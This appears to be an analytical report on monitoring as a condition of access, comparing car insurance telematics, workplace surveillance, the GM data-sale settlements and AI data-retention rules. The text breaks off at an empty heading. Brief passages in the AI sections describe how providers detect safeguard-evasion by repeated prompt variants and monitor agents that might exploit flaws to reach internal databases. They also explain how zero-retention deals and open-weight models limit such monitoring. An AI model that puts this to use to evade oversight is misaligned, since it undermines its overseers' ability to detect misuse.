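# Monitoring as a Condition of Access, and What It Shows About Consent to AI Oversight

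## How monitoring becomes a condition of access

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, the first of its "Mythos-class" models, on general sale, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic stored neither their prompts (the questions, instructions and documents a customer sends to a model) nor the model's outputs. They had to give up this arrangement to use the new model, because Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period on every platform that offered it. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

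This is a case of monitored access, an arrangement in which a person or organisation gets a service, a job or a price only by accepting identification or observation. Other industries used it before AI companies did. Car insurers cut premiums for drivers who let a device record how they drive, employers log workers' screens and locations as a condition of the job, and banks verify a customer's identity before opening an account. These older cases have run long enough to produce evidence of how monitoring affects people, which most AI cases have not.

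### Discounts, conditions and legal duties

Monitored access takes three forms, which differ in what a person loses by refusing to be monitored and in who can drop the requirement.

The mildest arrangement is a discount for accepting monitoring. The standard example is telematics, in which a plug-in device, a phone or the car's own systems record how a car is driven, often to set insurance prices. *Telematics*, a background page from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, dates the first American programmes to the late 1990s, when two insurers began to offer discounts linked to mileage. A driver who refuses still gets insurance at the ordinary price. Some legislatures require insurers to keep monitoring optional. In Maryland, insurers may not require telematics for private car cover, with a few exceptions, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey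 Report* (2025).

Where monitoring is a condition of a job or service, anyone who refuses it loses the job or service. The Fable 5 rule is a condition of this kind, and so is most monitoring at work, since employers rarely put a separate price on it. In an OECD survey, 90% of managers in the United States said their firms had adopted at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across four European countries was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. Those figures include tools that only give instructions, so the share of firms that monitor may be lower. Still, an American who turns down one job because of monitoring has a fair chance of being monitored in the next.

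A legal duty on the provider looks the same to the customer as a condition the provider chose, but the provider cannot waive it. The main example is know-your-customer (KYC), a duty first developed in banking to verify who a customer is and to assess the risk before and during service. A customer cannot avoid KYC by negotiating with the bank or by switching to another bank under the same law. Only the legislature or regulator can lift the requirement. Proposals to extend KYC to cloud computing and AI would replace conditions that each company chooses with duties that all of them share.

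A discount for accepting monitoring can become a penalty for refusing it. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applied to personal data an argument that economists call unraveling. In one example, sellers have crates that hold up to 100 oranges. Buyers cannot open a crate before paying, and sellers may stay silent but face stiff penalties for lying. The seller with 100 oranges announces the number, because buyers will assume that a silent seller has fewer. The best crate among the silent sellers now holds 99, so its owner speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with a single orange. Safe drivers are in the same position as sellers with full crates. The safest accept the monitoring device to prove their safety, the insurer thinks worse of everyone who has not, and the next safest accept in turn. By the end, refusing the device amounts to admitting that one drives unsafely. Peppet found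 that a firm installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León was counting on this effect. One of its executives said that opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than joining.

Car insurance has not unravelled so far. Among the Maryland insurers that offer telematics, the share of policies enrolled rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 13.2% in 2023, still far from full disclosure. Jin and Vasserman (2021) give two reasons in *Buying Data from Consumers*, a study of more than a million customers of a large US insurer between 2012 and 2016. First, people dislike monitoring for reasons unrelated to bad driving (Jin and Vasserman put the average cost of that dislike at $93), so refusal is weak evidence of how someone drives. Second, the insurer could not surcharge refusers, because competitors would have taken them. In the three states where the study modelled competition, no other insurer offered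 monitoring until late 2016, so drivers could easily find unmonitored insurance elsewhere. That protection weakens if every competitor monitors. The AI market still had some of it in August 2026, when Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, was testing a way to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

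### Five questions for any arrangement

The form alone leaves out who watches, what they record, what consequences follow, who controls the record, and what a person loses by refusing.

| | Car insurance | Employment | Cloud computing | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches? | Insurer, often through an outside data firm | Employer | Company that rents out the machines | Company that runs the model, or its cloud partner |
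| What do they record? | Speed, braking, location, time of day, phone use | Computer activity, location, sound and video, data from wearables | Account holder, payment, amount of computing used | Prompts, outputs, automated safety flags |
| What follows? | Higher or lower premium | Coaching, evaluation, decisions about the job | Continued service, or a closed account | Review of flagged content, enforcement of usage rules |
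| Who controls the record? | Insurer, often for 5 to 25 years | Employer | Cloud provider | AI company or cloud partner, usually for 30 days; some customers hold their own |
| What does refusal cost? | The discount | Possibly the job | Service from that provider | The newest models |

Monitoring can be mild in one respect and severe in another. The AI company's 30-day retention period is short compared with those of Maryland's insurers, a few of which keep driving data indefinitely. But the insurers store data on braking and cornering, while the AI company may be storing legal advice or unpublished financial results. Drivers who accept a monitoring device to get a discount also risk paying more. In 2023, among Maryland policies in programmes that adjust prices at renewal, 31% got a decrease because of the driver's score and 24% got an increase.

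The answers are vaguest in employment. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, describes productivity as the main purpose of digital surveillance at work, with coaching and training as common uses of the results. In the public comments the agency reviewed, the tools named most often were cameras, microphones, computer monitoring software, location tracking and wearable devices, according to Biometric Update's *US workers concerned about employers' digital snooping*. Many employees do not know what their employer collects, how long it keeps the data or who sees it, the same outlet reported in *Digital surveillance tools are reshaping workplace privacy, GAO warns*. These employees have accepted monitoring without knowing enough to fill in the table.

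The better an AI company's new models are than its old ones, the more customers lose by refusing monitoring. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers keep earlier models on their old no-storage terms, and offers some of them a temporary exemption for newer models that the company may withdraw. A law firm content with last year's model loses little by refusing, but a bank whose competitors all use the latest one loses more, and the loss grows with each new release.

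Monitoring can also record people other than the one who accepted it. Some Maryland insurers said that once a policyholder installs a device, it collects data on anyone who drives the car. Similarly, a business that agrees to have its prompts retained also agrees on behalf of the employees who wrote them and the clients whose affairs they describe.

### Selection and the incentive effect

Suppose an insurer finds that monitored drivers have fewer accidents than unmonitored ones. One possible explanation is selection, meaning that people who accept monitoring differ in risk from those who refuse it. Careful drivers may have been more willing to accept a monitoring device because they expected it to earn them money, and the difference in accidents could appear even if nobody changed how they drove. Another possible explanation is the incentive effect, in which drivers take more care because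 they are being monitored. Peppet quotes a driver who said, "Since I know I'm being watched, I'm on my best behavior."

Either selection or the incentive effect will make a monitoring programme look successful, but they can be separated by observing what happens when monitoring ends. The monitored drivers' safety advantage would persist after they unplugged the device if selection explained all of it, and disappear if the incentive effect did. Jin and Vasserman could test this because the insurer monitored new customers only during their first six-month policy period. They followed the same drivers into later periods and compared the change in their safety with that of unmonitored drivers over the same months.

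In the first period, monitored drivers made about 0.014 fewer claims each than similar unmonitored drivers. When monitoring ended, their claims rose by about 0.009 relative to the unmonitored group. The incentive effect therefore accounts for 64% of the gap, and selection for the rest. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to the device would have overstated its effect on driving by more than half. Even so, Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring a driver for the full six months would make them about 30% less risky during that time.

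The split matters most when someone proposes to monitor everybody. An insurer could then learn nothing from who volunteers, and any gain in safety would have to come from changed behaviour. Jin and Vasserman suspect that this gain would be smaller in the whole population than among volunteers, because people who refuse monitoring may be less able to change how they drive.

When monitoring is a condition of access, it is harder to tell whether it changed people's behavior or only changed who was monitored than when it is offered for a discount. Drivers who refused the device stayed on as customers, so their claims stayed in the data. An AI company that requires monitoring in exchange for a model can't observe the people who refuse. If misuse on its service then falls, the company can't tell from its own logs whether the misusers stopped or went elsewhere.

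Anthropic's stated reason for keeping data is detection, rather than deterrence or sorting. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone submits hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Detection can work even if no customer changes their behaviour, but only on traffic that reaches the detector, so selection matters here too.

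### Agents, zero data retention and open-weight models

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as browsers, code and business software, whereas a chatbot answers and waits for the next message. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) consider a system more of an agent the more it acts directly in the world, towards long-term goals, with little human direction on how to reach them. One of their examples is planning and booking a holiday on a user's behalf. The same model can power a chatbot or an agent, and much of the difference lies in the software around it, which supplies memory, tools and a way of planning.

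AI agents make it harder to say who does the monitoring. Chan and colleagues distinguish the developer, who builds the system, from the deployer, who runs it and serves it to users, and from the compute provider, who supplies the hardware. One company may be all three. The deployer can generally see every output and could record every input, though it may choose not to for privacy reasons. An outside service sees only the agent's dealings with it. A flight-booking site, for example, sees the booking but not the conversation that led to it.

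Agents also change the purpose of monitoring. A telematics device observes the driver, while monitoring an agent means observing both the customer, who may intend harm, and the agent itself, which may do things the customer never asked for, such as exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists both among the targets of the company's newer monitoring system. A business that intends no harm may therefore want monitoring for its own protection, and it could dispute who holds the data while still accepting the monitoring.

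A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the kind that the Fable 5 rule displaced, is a contractual promise that the AI provider will not keep prompts or outputs after processing a request. Anthropic still reserves the right to store data where it must comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that check content for signs of harm. ZDR limits storage more than inspection, because software can still screen each request as it passes. Without stored text, however, the software cannot compare today's request with last week's.

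A user can run an open-weight model without the developer seeing how they use it, because its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, are available to download. A firm that runs the model on its own computers doesn't send its prompts to anyone else. If it rents machines instead, the cloud provider still knows who is paying and how much computing they use. A firm that chooses an open-weight model gives up whatever the best closed models can do that open-weight ones cannot.

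Monitored access can fail in two ways even if the detection software makes no mistakes. First, the people who stay may lose trust. GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025) found that monitoring can make workers feel safer but can also increase stress and anxiety, depending partly on how open employers are about what they collect. Customers of an AI service who distrust its owner may keep their accounts but stop asking lawful questions. The second failure is displacement, in which activity moves to a channel with less monitoring or none. People planning an attack have the strongest reason to move, but a hospital or law firm may also leave to protect confidentiality. The provider would then hold detailed records on the customers who posed the least risk.

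## Trading driving data for cheaper insurance

Drivers join a telematics programme before they know how their data will affect the price. In the programme that Jin and Vasserman studied, the insurer invited only new customers, and asked them to decide just before it showed them its prices. It told them that high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking would count against them. It also told them the average and range of the later discounts, but not the formula for calculating a discount from their driving. Everyone who enrolled got a discount on the first six months regardless of how they drove, which averaged 4.6% in the states that the study modelled.

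The insurer then posted a small device, which the driver kept plugged into the car for about 100 to 150 days of driving. The device beeped when it recorded a penalised habit, and drivers could look up their trips online. At the end of the fifth month, the insurer reduced the record to a single score and used it to set the renewal price. The average discount at renewal was about 7%. A few drivers got a surcharge instead, and the adjustment carried over into later renewals.

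About 27% of drivers who started the monitoring program did not finish it. Nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period, when the insurer sent them forecasts of their discount. Anyone who left after that got the maximum surcharge. Drivers therefore had a fair idea of what sharing their data would earn or cost them before they had to commit.

The insurer did not use the driving data to handle claims when monitored drivers had accidents. Its privacy policy barred it from sharing data that identified a driver, and its competitors' price filings show no evidence that they used the scores.

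### How much safer drivers became

Jin and Vasserman followed drivers in 22 states for a little under two years each on average. They left out policies that covered several drivers or cars, so that the person who bought the insurance was also the person driving. They measured risk by counting liability claims, which arise when a driver is at least partly at fault in an accident involving someone else. These accidents are harder to hide than ones involving only the driver, because the other party usually wants to be paid. Drivers average about one such claim every ten years, so detecting a change in the rate takes a very large sample.

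The estimated 30% reduction in risk assumes that the device records for a full six months. It stayed in the car for only 142 days on average, and the study measured a 23% reduction.

The comparison with unmonitored drivers would be misleading if the two groups' claims were following different trends for reasons unrelated to the device. Jin and Vasserman repeated the comparison for later periods, when the insurer was monitoring nobody in the sample, and found no such difference in trends. They could not do the same for the period before monitoring because they had no claims records from before the drivers joined the company.

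People in the study drove more carefully, but they could win a discount and also knew that a device was recording them, and the data cannot separate the two motives. An employer or an AI company that monitors people without paying them for good behaviour should not expect an effect of the same size.

In the six months after the device was removed, drivers who had finished the programme were 22% safer than those who had refused it. But the best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer claims than the refusers, while the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more. Many risky drivers had volunteered, so the insurer learned more about a driver's safety from the score than from enrolment alone.

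Claims are too rare to show which habits changed, but readings from the devices can. In another US insurer's programme, which also recorded for six months, drivers braked hard about 21% less often by the end, but the distance they drove did not measurably change. This is plausible because braking earlier barely inconveniences a driver, while driving less means giving up trips. Participants improved even though the insurer never charged them more than other customers. The readings stopped when drivers returned the device, so they can't show whether the gentler braking lasted. Jin and Vasserman found that claims rose after monitoring ended, which suggests that much of the improvement fades.

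### Why refusing stayed cheap

Insurance prices can illustrate the unravelling that Peppet described. An insurer might cover three equally large groups of drivers, whose accidents cost it $600, $900 and $1,500 a year per person. If it cannot tell them apart and, for simplicity, makes no profit, it charges everyone the average of $1,000. If it then offers to charge monitored drivers exactly what they cost, the safest group saves $400 by accepting and leaves the pool. The remaining drivers cost $1,200 on average, so the price without monitoring rises to $1,200. The middle group, which would have saved only $100 at the start, now saves $300 by accepting, so it leaves too, and anyone who still refuses monitoring pays $1,500.

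For a driver in the middle group who dislikes being monitored, refusing now costs $600 a year, up from $100. The cost rose because other drivers accepted monitoring, not because of any change in this driver's habits or the insurer's offer to monitored drivers.

This process barely began in the real market. Only 10% to 20% of the insurer's new customers completed the monitoring, and monitored drivers made up 3% of the market in the three states the study modelled. Low take-up limits the price increase for people who refuse. If 15% of the drivers in the example accepted monitoring, all from the safest group, the price for the rest would rise only from $1,000 to about $1,071.

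Most drivers declined monitoring because the reward was too small to overcome their reluctance. Jin and Vasserman estimated that reluctance by calculating how large a hidden cost would explain why so many drivers declined, given what each could expect to gain. Their average estimate of $93 is about 12% of a year's liability premium, well above the 7% that the average monitored driver saved at renewal. The estimates range from $10 to $187 and are lower for safer drivers, who also stood to gain more from monitoring. The $93 includes the nuisance of the device, the effort of driving carefully and any misunderstanding of the offer, as well as concerns about privacy.

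Competition kept the insurer from charging more to drivers who refused monitoring. The law requires drivers to have liability insurance, so an insurer without competitors could set the surcharge for refusing high enough to bring everyone into monitoring, which would make monitoring effectively a condition of coverage. Jin and Vasserman calculated that, if competitors' prices stayed fixed, the insurer would profit most by adding a surcharge of only 2.7% for refusing and raising the discount for enrolling to 22.1%. Competition had this effect even though drivers were slow to switch insurers. The average customer could have saved about $284 a year by switching.

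Participation in usage-based insurance more than doubled between 2016, when the study's data ended, and 2023, according to research by the market research firm J.D. Power cited on the blog of Smartcar (2024), which sells vehicle data services to insurers. It was still a minority choice in Maryland in 2023. Offers spread faster than enrollment, and by 2017 insurers with over 60% of the US market had a monitoring option.

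### Who gains when the insurer keeps the data

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme left the average driver $11.60 a year better off than in a market without monitoring. The insurer's profit rose by $7.90 per driver, while its competitors' fell by $6.20 because the insurer won some of their safest customers. The total gain was $13.30 per driver, or 1.7% of premiums, and 64% of it came from safer driving during the monitored months. Preventing an accident saves money for everyone involved, while sorting drivers by risk mostly moves money between people and companies.

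The insurer kept the scores to itself, so competitors didn't know which drivers it had identified as safe. If the data showed that a driver was 30% less risky than expected, the insurer could offer a much smaller discount and still keep the customer. One remedy would be to make the insurer share its monitoring data with competitors. The study simulated this rule and compared it with two cases in which the data stay private, one with the prices the insurer actually charged and one with the prices that would have earned it the most.

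| | Private data, actual prices | Private data, most profitable prices | Shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for enrolling | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Insurer's profit per driver per year | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Consumers' gain over actual prices, per driver per year | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |
| Total gain over actual prices, per driver per year | – | $8.40 | $2.90 |

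Once competitors can see the scores, they offer safe drivers lower renewal prices, and the insurer has to lower its own somewhat in response. But the insurer now expects to lose part of what it spent on recruiting those drivers, so it offers less to new volunteers, and fewer people enrol. Consumers still gain $2.20 each under the sharing rule compared with the insurer's actual prices. Jin and Vasserman's conclusion that public data would hurt consumers holds only in comparison with the most profitable prices, which the insurer was not charging.

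The right comparison depends on whether insurers would ever move to the more profitable prices. Pressure from regulators and caution among managers had kept this insurer from doing so. The simulation also assumes that competitors do not start their own monitoring programmes. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise modelled on patents, in which the insurer would keep the data to itself for a short time and then have to share it. That would preserve some of the reward for collecting data while limiting how long the insurer could profit from knowing more than its competitors.

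### General Motors and OnStar

Both the insurer's programme and the simulated sharing rule assume that drivers know they are trading data for a price. According to US regulators, the carmaker General Motors (GM) sold driving data to brokers without telling the drivers, some of whom paid higher premiums as a result.

The data came from Smart Driver, a feature of GM's OnStar connected-car service. *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the allegations in a complaint by the state of Oregon. GM launched the feature in 2015 as a way to help people drive more safely. It recorded hard braking, acceleration and cornering, high speeds, seat belt use, late-night driving and the times of trips. That year GM began selling the data to Verisk Analytics, and in 2019 it signed a similar deal with LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The two firms turned the data into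 reports and ratings for insurers. From 2018 GM also logged each car's exact position every three seconds and licensed that data to another company.

Nguyen (2026), writing for Oregon's justice department in *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*, recounts that GM had promised drivers it would not share their data with insurers without permission. Drivers could separately join an insurance discount programme, for which GM said it would share only anonymous data. The states allege that GM was selling identifiable data on everyone enrolled in Smart Driver, whether or not they had asked for a discount.

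Many drivers had little chance to consider the offer. Smalley (2026) reported in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that most signed up at a dealership while buying a car, and that dealership staff allegedly earned bonuses for enrolling them. The states also say GM wrongly told more than 370,000 enrolled drivers that they were not in the programme. When GM found the mistake, it removed the drivers without telling them and left the data it had already sold with the brokers and insurers.

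Selling the data this way removes most of what made the insurer's programme a fair trade. A driver with a plug-in device knew who would use the recordings, saw a forecast of the discount and could send the device back. A Smart Driver user might get no discount and learn about the sale only when their premium went up, or never. Refusing an insurer's device did not protect drivers either, because the insurer could buy a similar record from a broker.

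Selling driving data without drivers' knowledge also loses much of the safety benefit of monitoring. Drivers who do not know that insurers will see their data have no reason to brake gently to keep their premiums down. Smart Driver may still have made some people more careful, since GM presented it as a safety aid, but insurers would mainly have gained a way to sort drivers by risk. Jin and Vasserman estimate that safer driving produced nearly two-thirds of the total gain from monitoring.

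GM made around $2 per driver from its sales to the two brokers, based on revenue of more than $20 million nationwide in Oregon's complaint and the nearly 10.3 million drivers reported in Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's study had to expect a gain of $93 to accept monitoring from an insurer that kept the data to itself. The two figures come from different groups of people, and a system built into the car saves its owner the trouble of a separate device. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that many GM drivers would have turned down an honest offer of a share in the proceeds.

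The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced its complaint against GM and OnStar in January 2025. It alleged that they had used a misleading enrolment process and sold precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without drivers' consent. GM had already closed Smart Driver after an outcry over a 2024 *New York Times* report.

The FTC finalized its order against GM in January 2026. The order bars GM for five years from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on individuals for insurers and lenders. For 20 years, GM must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. It must also let drivers get a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and, where the car allows it, switch off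 precise location tracking.

State cases also led to financial penalties. In May 2026 GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million, the largest fine under the state's privacy law, according to Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026). The case was also the state attorney general's first action to enforce data minimisation, the requirement that a company limit its use of personal information. Insurance Journal's *GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe* (2026) reports that the data GM sold about Californians included names, phone numbers and home addresses.

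In October 2026 GM agreed to pay a further $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia, roughly ten times what it had earned from the sales. GM did not admit wrongdoing, and told Smalley that the agreement concerned a product it had ended in 2024 and reinforced steps it had already taken on privacy. The settlement again requires express consent. The Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors* explains that GM must also supervise and train dealership staff so that they do not enroll people without approval, and submit to regular internal and external privacy assessments. In a separate suit, still open at the end of October, Texas is asking for penalties of up to $10,000 per offence and a court order that GM delete the data.

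These orders bind GM and rely mainly on drivers' express consent. Asking for it would have stopped the undisclosed sales, but a buyer hurrying through paperwork at a dealership may agree to a clearly worded form without weighing it. California also bars insurers from using this kind of driving data to set rates, according to The Law Reporters' *GM to Pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Investigation* (2026). GM also sold Californians' data, exposing where they lived and drove, but their insurers could not lawfully charge them more because of it.

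## Monitoring employees: performance, stress and rule-breaking

Car insurers record driving to set premiums, but employers can record most of what a person does in a working day, and the record can affect that person's pay, training or chance of keeping the job. Research on the effects of workplace monitoring also goes back further, to the 1980s.

### What employers record and how they use it

Some employers monitor work in close detail. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a marketing company in Florida whose software takes a screenshot of each employee's desktop every ten minutes and logs the time spent on each activity. The company uses the data to judge productivity and find people who break rules. Amazon collects data from its delivery drivers' phones to check how efficiently and safely they drive.

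How intrusive monitoring feels depends partly on what it observes. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, rank three types of monitoring by invasiveness. The most invasive type tracks thoughts, feelings or bodily signals, for example by reading personal emails or measuring heart rate. Tracking a person's location or filming them comes next, and measuring the work itself, such as typing speed, is the least invasive.

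Employers use monitoring results in different ways. Many compare workers with each other or with a target, then pay bonuses to those who meet it and retrain or dismiss those who repeatedly miss it. Others use the record only as feedback to help people improve, with no effect on pay. Some monitor for safety or to document events, as police forces do with body cameras. Some give no reason for monitoring. The purpose may not be clear from the device, since an employer can use a location tracker to follow a worker all day or only to find them after an accident.

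### Performance and stress across many studies

The usual argument for monitoring is that employers who cannot see how hard people work get less effort than they pay for, so monitoring should raise output. The opposing argument is that workers do less when monitored, because monitoring adds pressure and signals distrust. They may also concentrate on the parts of the job that the employer measures and neglect the rest.

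Two research teams have tried to settle the question by meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. A 2020 draft by Ravid and colleagues covered 73 separate groups of people, 17,512 in all. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covered 70 groups. Both teams reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that monitoring and the outcome are unrelated. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each average is.

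| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance overall | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Performance of core tasks | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | – |
| Behaviour that harms the employer | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

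The draft showed a small gain in how well people did their core tasks. Ravid and colleagues enlarged the analysis to 94 groups and 23,461 people for the version published in 2022, and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. They again found that monitoring is associated with more stress. The two teams now agree on both points.

The two analyses disagree about job satisfaction. Siegel and colleagues found that it was lower among monitored workers, while Ravid and colleagues' draft found hardly any difference. The draft also found a stronger link between monitoring and stress. Some of the difference comes from method. Ravid and colleagues corrected for imprecise questionnaires, which raised their stress figure from 0.17 to 0.19. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand-washing in hospitals, reasoning that hand-washing, unlike most work, is a single, well-defined act. That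 may have excluded some cases where monitoring works best.

A correlation of 0.11 is small. If an employer monitored half its workers and stress levels followed a bell curve, about 54% of the monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with 46% of the rest. At a correlation of 0.19, the figures would be about 58% and 42%. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects matter when people live with them for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but an average across separate studies cannot show whether a person's stress builds up or fades over time.

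The averages also hide variation between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues' estimates imply that the true correlation with performance is between −0.11 and 0.09 in about two-thirds of settings, so some employers would see a modest gain and others a modest loss. Call centres may be among those that gain. In one of the field studies in *The Invisible Eye*, employees whose work the employer assessed more often scored higher on call quality.

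### Correlation and cause

Pooling many studies makes an average more precise, but it does not remove a bias that the studies share. Most workplace studies compare monitored employees with employees who are monitored less or not at all. Repetitive jobs are the easiest to monitor, and they may be stressful with or without monitoring. An employer may also install cameras because staff were already stealing. Monitoring would then correlate with stress and theft even if it caused neither.

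Experiments avoid this problem by assigning monitoring at random. In Siegel and colleagues' collection, almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, but almost none of the workplace studies were. The link with stress appears only in the workplace studies, where the correlation was 0.16 (0.10 to 0.23), compared with 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) in the laboratory. Employers may monitor jobs that were already stressful, or laboratory tasks may be too short and trivial to cause stress, with no job at stake. In one experiment students spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Monitoring probably does cause some stress at work, but the evidence is weaker than the narrow intervals suggest.

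The finding on performance has the opposite weakness, because 24 of the 32 groups behind it took part in laboratory studies. It mainly shows that monitoring does little to improve performance on short tasks with nothing at stake. In the eight workplace groups, the correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11), which is consistent with a small benefit.

### A phone factory behind a curtain

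A field experiment can test cause and effect among people doing their real jobs. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) reports one from southern China, in what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory. Managers could see the whole factory floor, and computers tracked each production line's output and defects.

Before the experiment, three students took jobs on the lines without telling their co-workers they were doing research. Experienced workers taught them faster ways of working and warned them to return to the official method whenever a manager came near. One job was to put bar-code stickers on small metal covers and scan each one. The rules required workers to attach the stickers one at a time and scan them afterwards. Workers preferred to scan the stickers while they were still on the roll and then apply them with one hand, which one student judged to be at least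 four times as fast. Workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money from the shortcut. They hid it because explaining it to managers took effort and using it openly could get them into trouble.

Bernstein then had curtains hung around two of the factory's 16 comparable lines, chosen at random, for five months. Defect-free output rose from 216 to 240 units an hour behind the curtains and slipped from 219 to 218 on the other lines, a relative gain of about 25 units, or 12%. Bernstein's other statistical models, most of which allow for differences between individual lines, give estimates as low as 15 units.

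People sometimes work harder just because they know researchers are studying them. The night shift was a check on this effect, because its workers believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. Their output rose even more than the day shift's.

Workers behind the curtains moved between tasks to clear bottlenecks and learned their neighbours' jobs. They tried out ideas before they had to defend them. On one line, they copied the English error messages and had an engineer translate them so they could fix simple faults themselves. They also spent less time watching for managers and dealing with passers-by who picked up the parts.

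Monitoring continued behind the curtains. Computers still counted every unit and managers could walk in whenever they liked, but they could no longer casually watch how people worked. The curtains also cut out distractions and made the workers feel more like a team, so privacy from managers may not explain the whole gain. Only two lines were behind curtains, so some peculiarity of either could have affected the result.

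### Monitoring and the sense of responsibility

Bernstein's workers broke rules to get more done. Siegel and colleagues' analysis covers behaviour that harms the employer, such as wasting its resources or deliberately working slowly. Only one of the 11 groups behind that figure came from a laboratory, so it could easily reflect employers monitoring staff who already misbehaved.

Thiel and colleagues began with the same kind of evidence. They surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property, steal equipment and ignore instructions. To find out whether monitoring was the cause, they gave another 200 employees tasks, warning half of them beforehand about electronic surveillance. Everyone then had an opportunity to cheat, and the employees who had been warned were more likely to do so.

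Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. People follow rules partly because they fear punishment and partly because of their own moral standards. Someone under surveillance may start to feel that the supervisor is responsible for their conduct, and so be guided less by their own standards. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior.

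Fair treatment reduced the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants got the promised cash reward. Monitored participants who were treated fairly cheated less than those who were not.

Resentment could produce much the same results. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers who take monitoring as a sign of distrust may misbehave to get even. Fair treatment should reduce resentment too. The participants' answers about responsibility favour Thiel and colleagues' account, though people who have just cheated have a motive to say someone else was responsible. Thiel and colleagues' article for managers gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so a company could not use it to work out whether monitoring would cause more rule-breaking than it deters.

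### Theft in restaurants

Monitoring deters some misconduct, and the best evidence comes from American restaurants. Waiters there earn much of their income from tips, and some add to it by stealing. In the most common scam, after a customer pays for a drink, the waiter uses the restaurant's computer to move the drink to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same one. The waiter reprints the first bill without the drink and pockets the difference.

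In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants in five chains as they adopted a program called Restaurant Guard. The program searched sales records for signs of theft by waiters and sent managers a weekly report naming those responsible. The vendor scheduled installations to suit its own staff rather than starting with the restaurants that had the most theft, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the program with those still waiting for it. The vendor also ran the program on older records, which showed how much waiters had been stealing before monitoring began.

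Detected theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, and sales of drinks, the main target of theft, rose by 10.5%. The reduction in theft grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third.

The increase in revenue was more than 100 times the fall in detected theft. Restaurant Guard reported only cases too blatant for a waiter to explain away, so some of the extra revenue may be money that waiters had been stealing undetected. Pierce and colleagues also think waiters worked harder at selling and serving to replace their lost income. Tips rose by about 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8% of the bill, which fits that explanation. The published version of *Cleaning House* considers other reasons too, including that staff may have felt managers were now watching everything more closely.

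Most of the improvement came from waiters responding to new incentives. The same waiters stole less and sold about $2 more an hour after the program arrived. A smaller part came from turnover, since waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave than others. They seldom left within two weeks of a report about them, which suggests that most resigned because the job now paid less, rather than being fired. Few managers wanted to fire thieves, because they would have had to replace a large share of their staff and train the new hires. Most managers announced the new system or let word of it spread.

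Restaurant Guard looked for a few specific acts that every waiter knew to be theft, and it traced each one to a named person. Thiel and colleagues' participants knew only that they were under surveillance. That difference may explain why monitoring reduced misconduct in one study and increased it in the other. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can work when it is aimed at one kind of misconduct and has immediate consequences. Waiters could also make up the lost money honestly, which workers on a fixed wage cannot do. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021), an experiment with gig workers, found that telling workers about the company's values also reduced misconduct.

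### What makes monitoring less harmful

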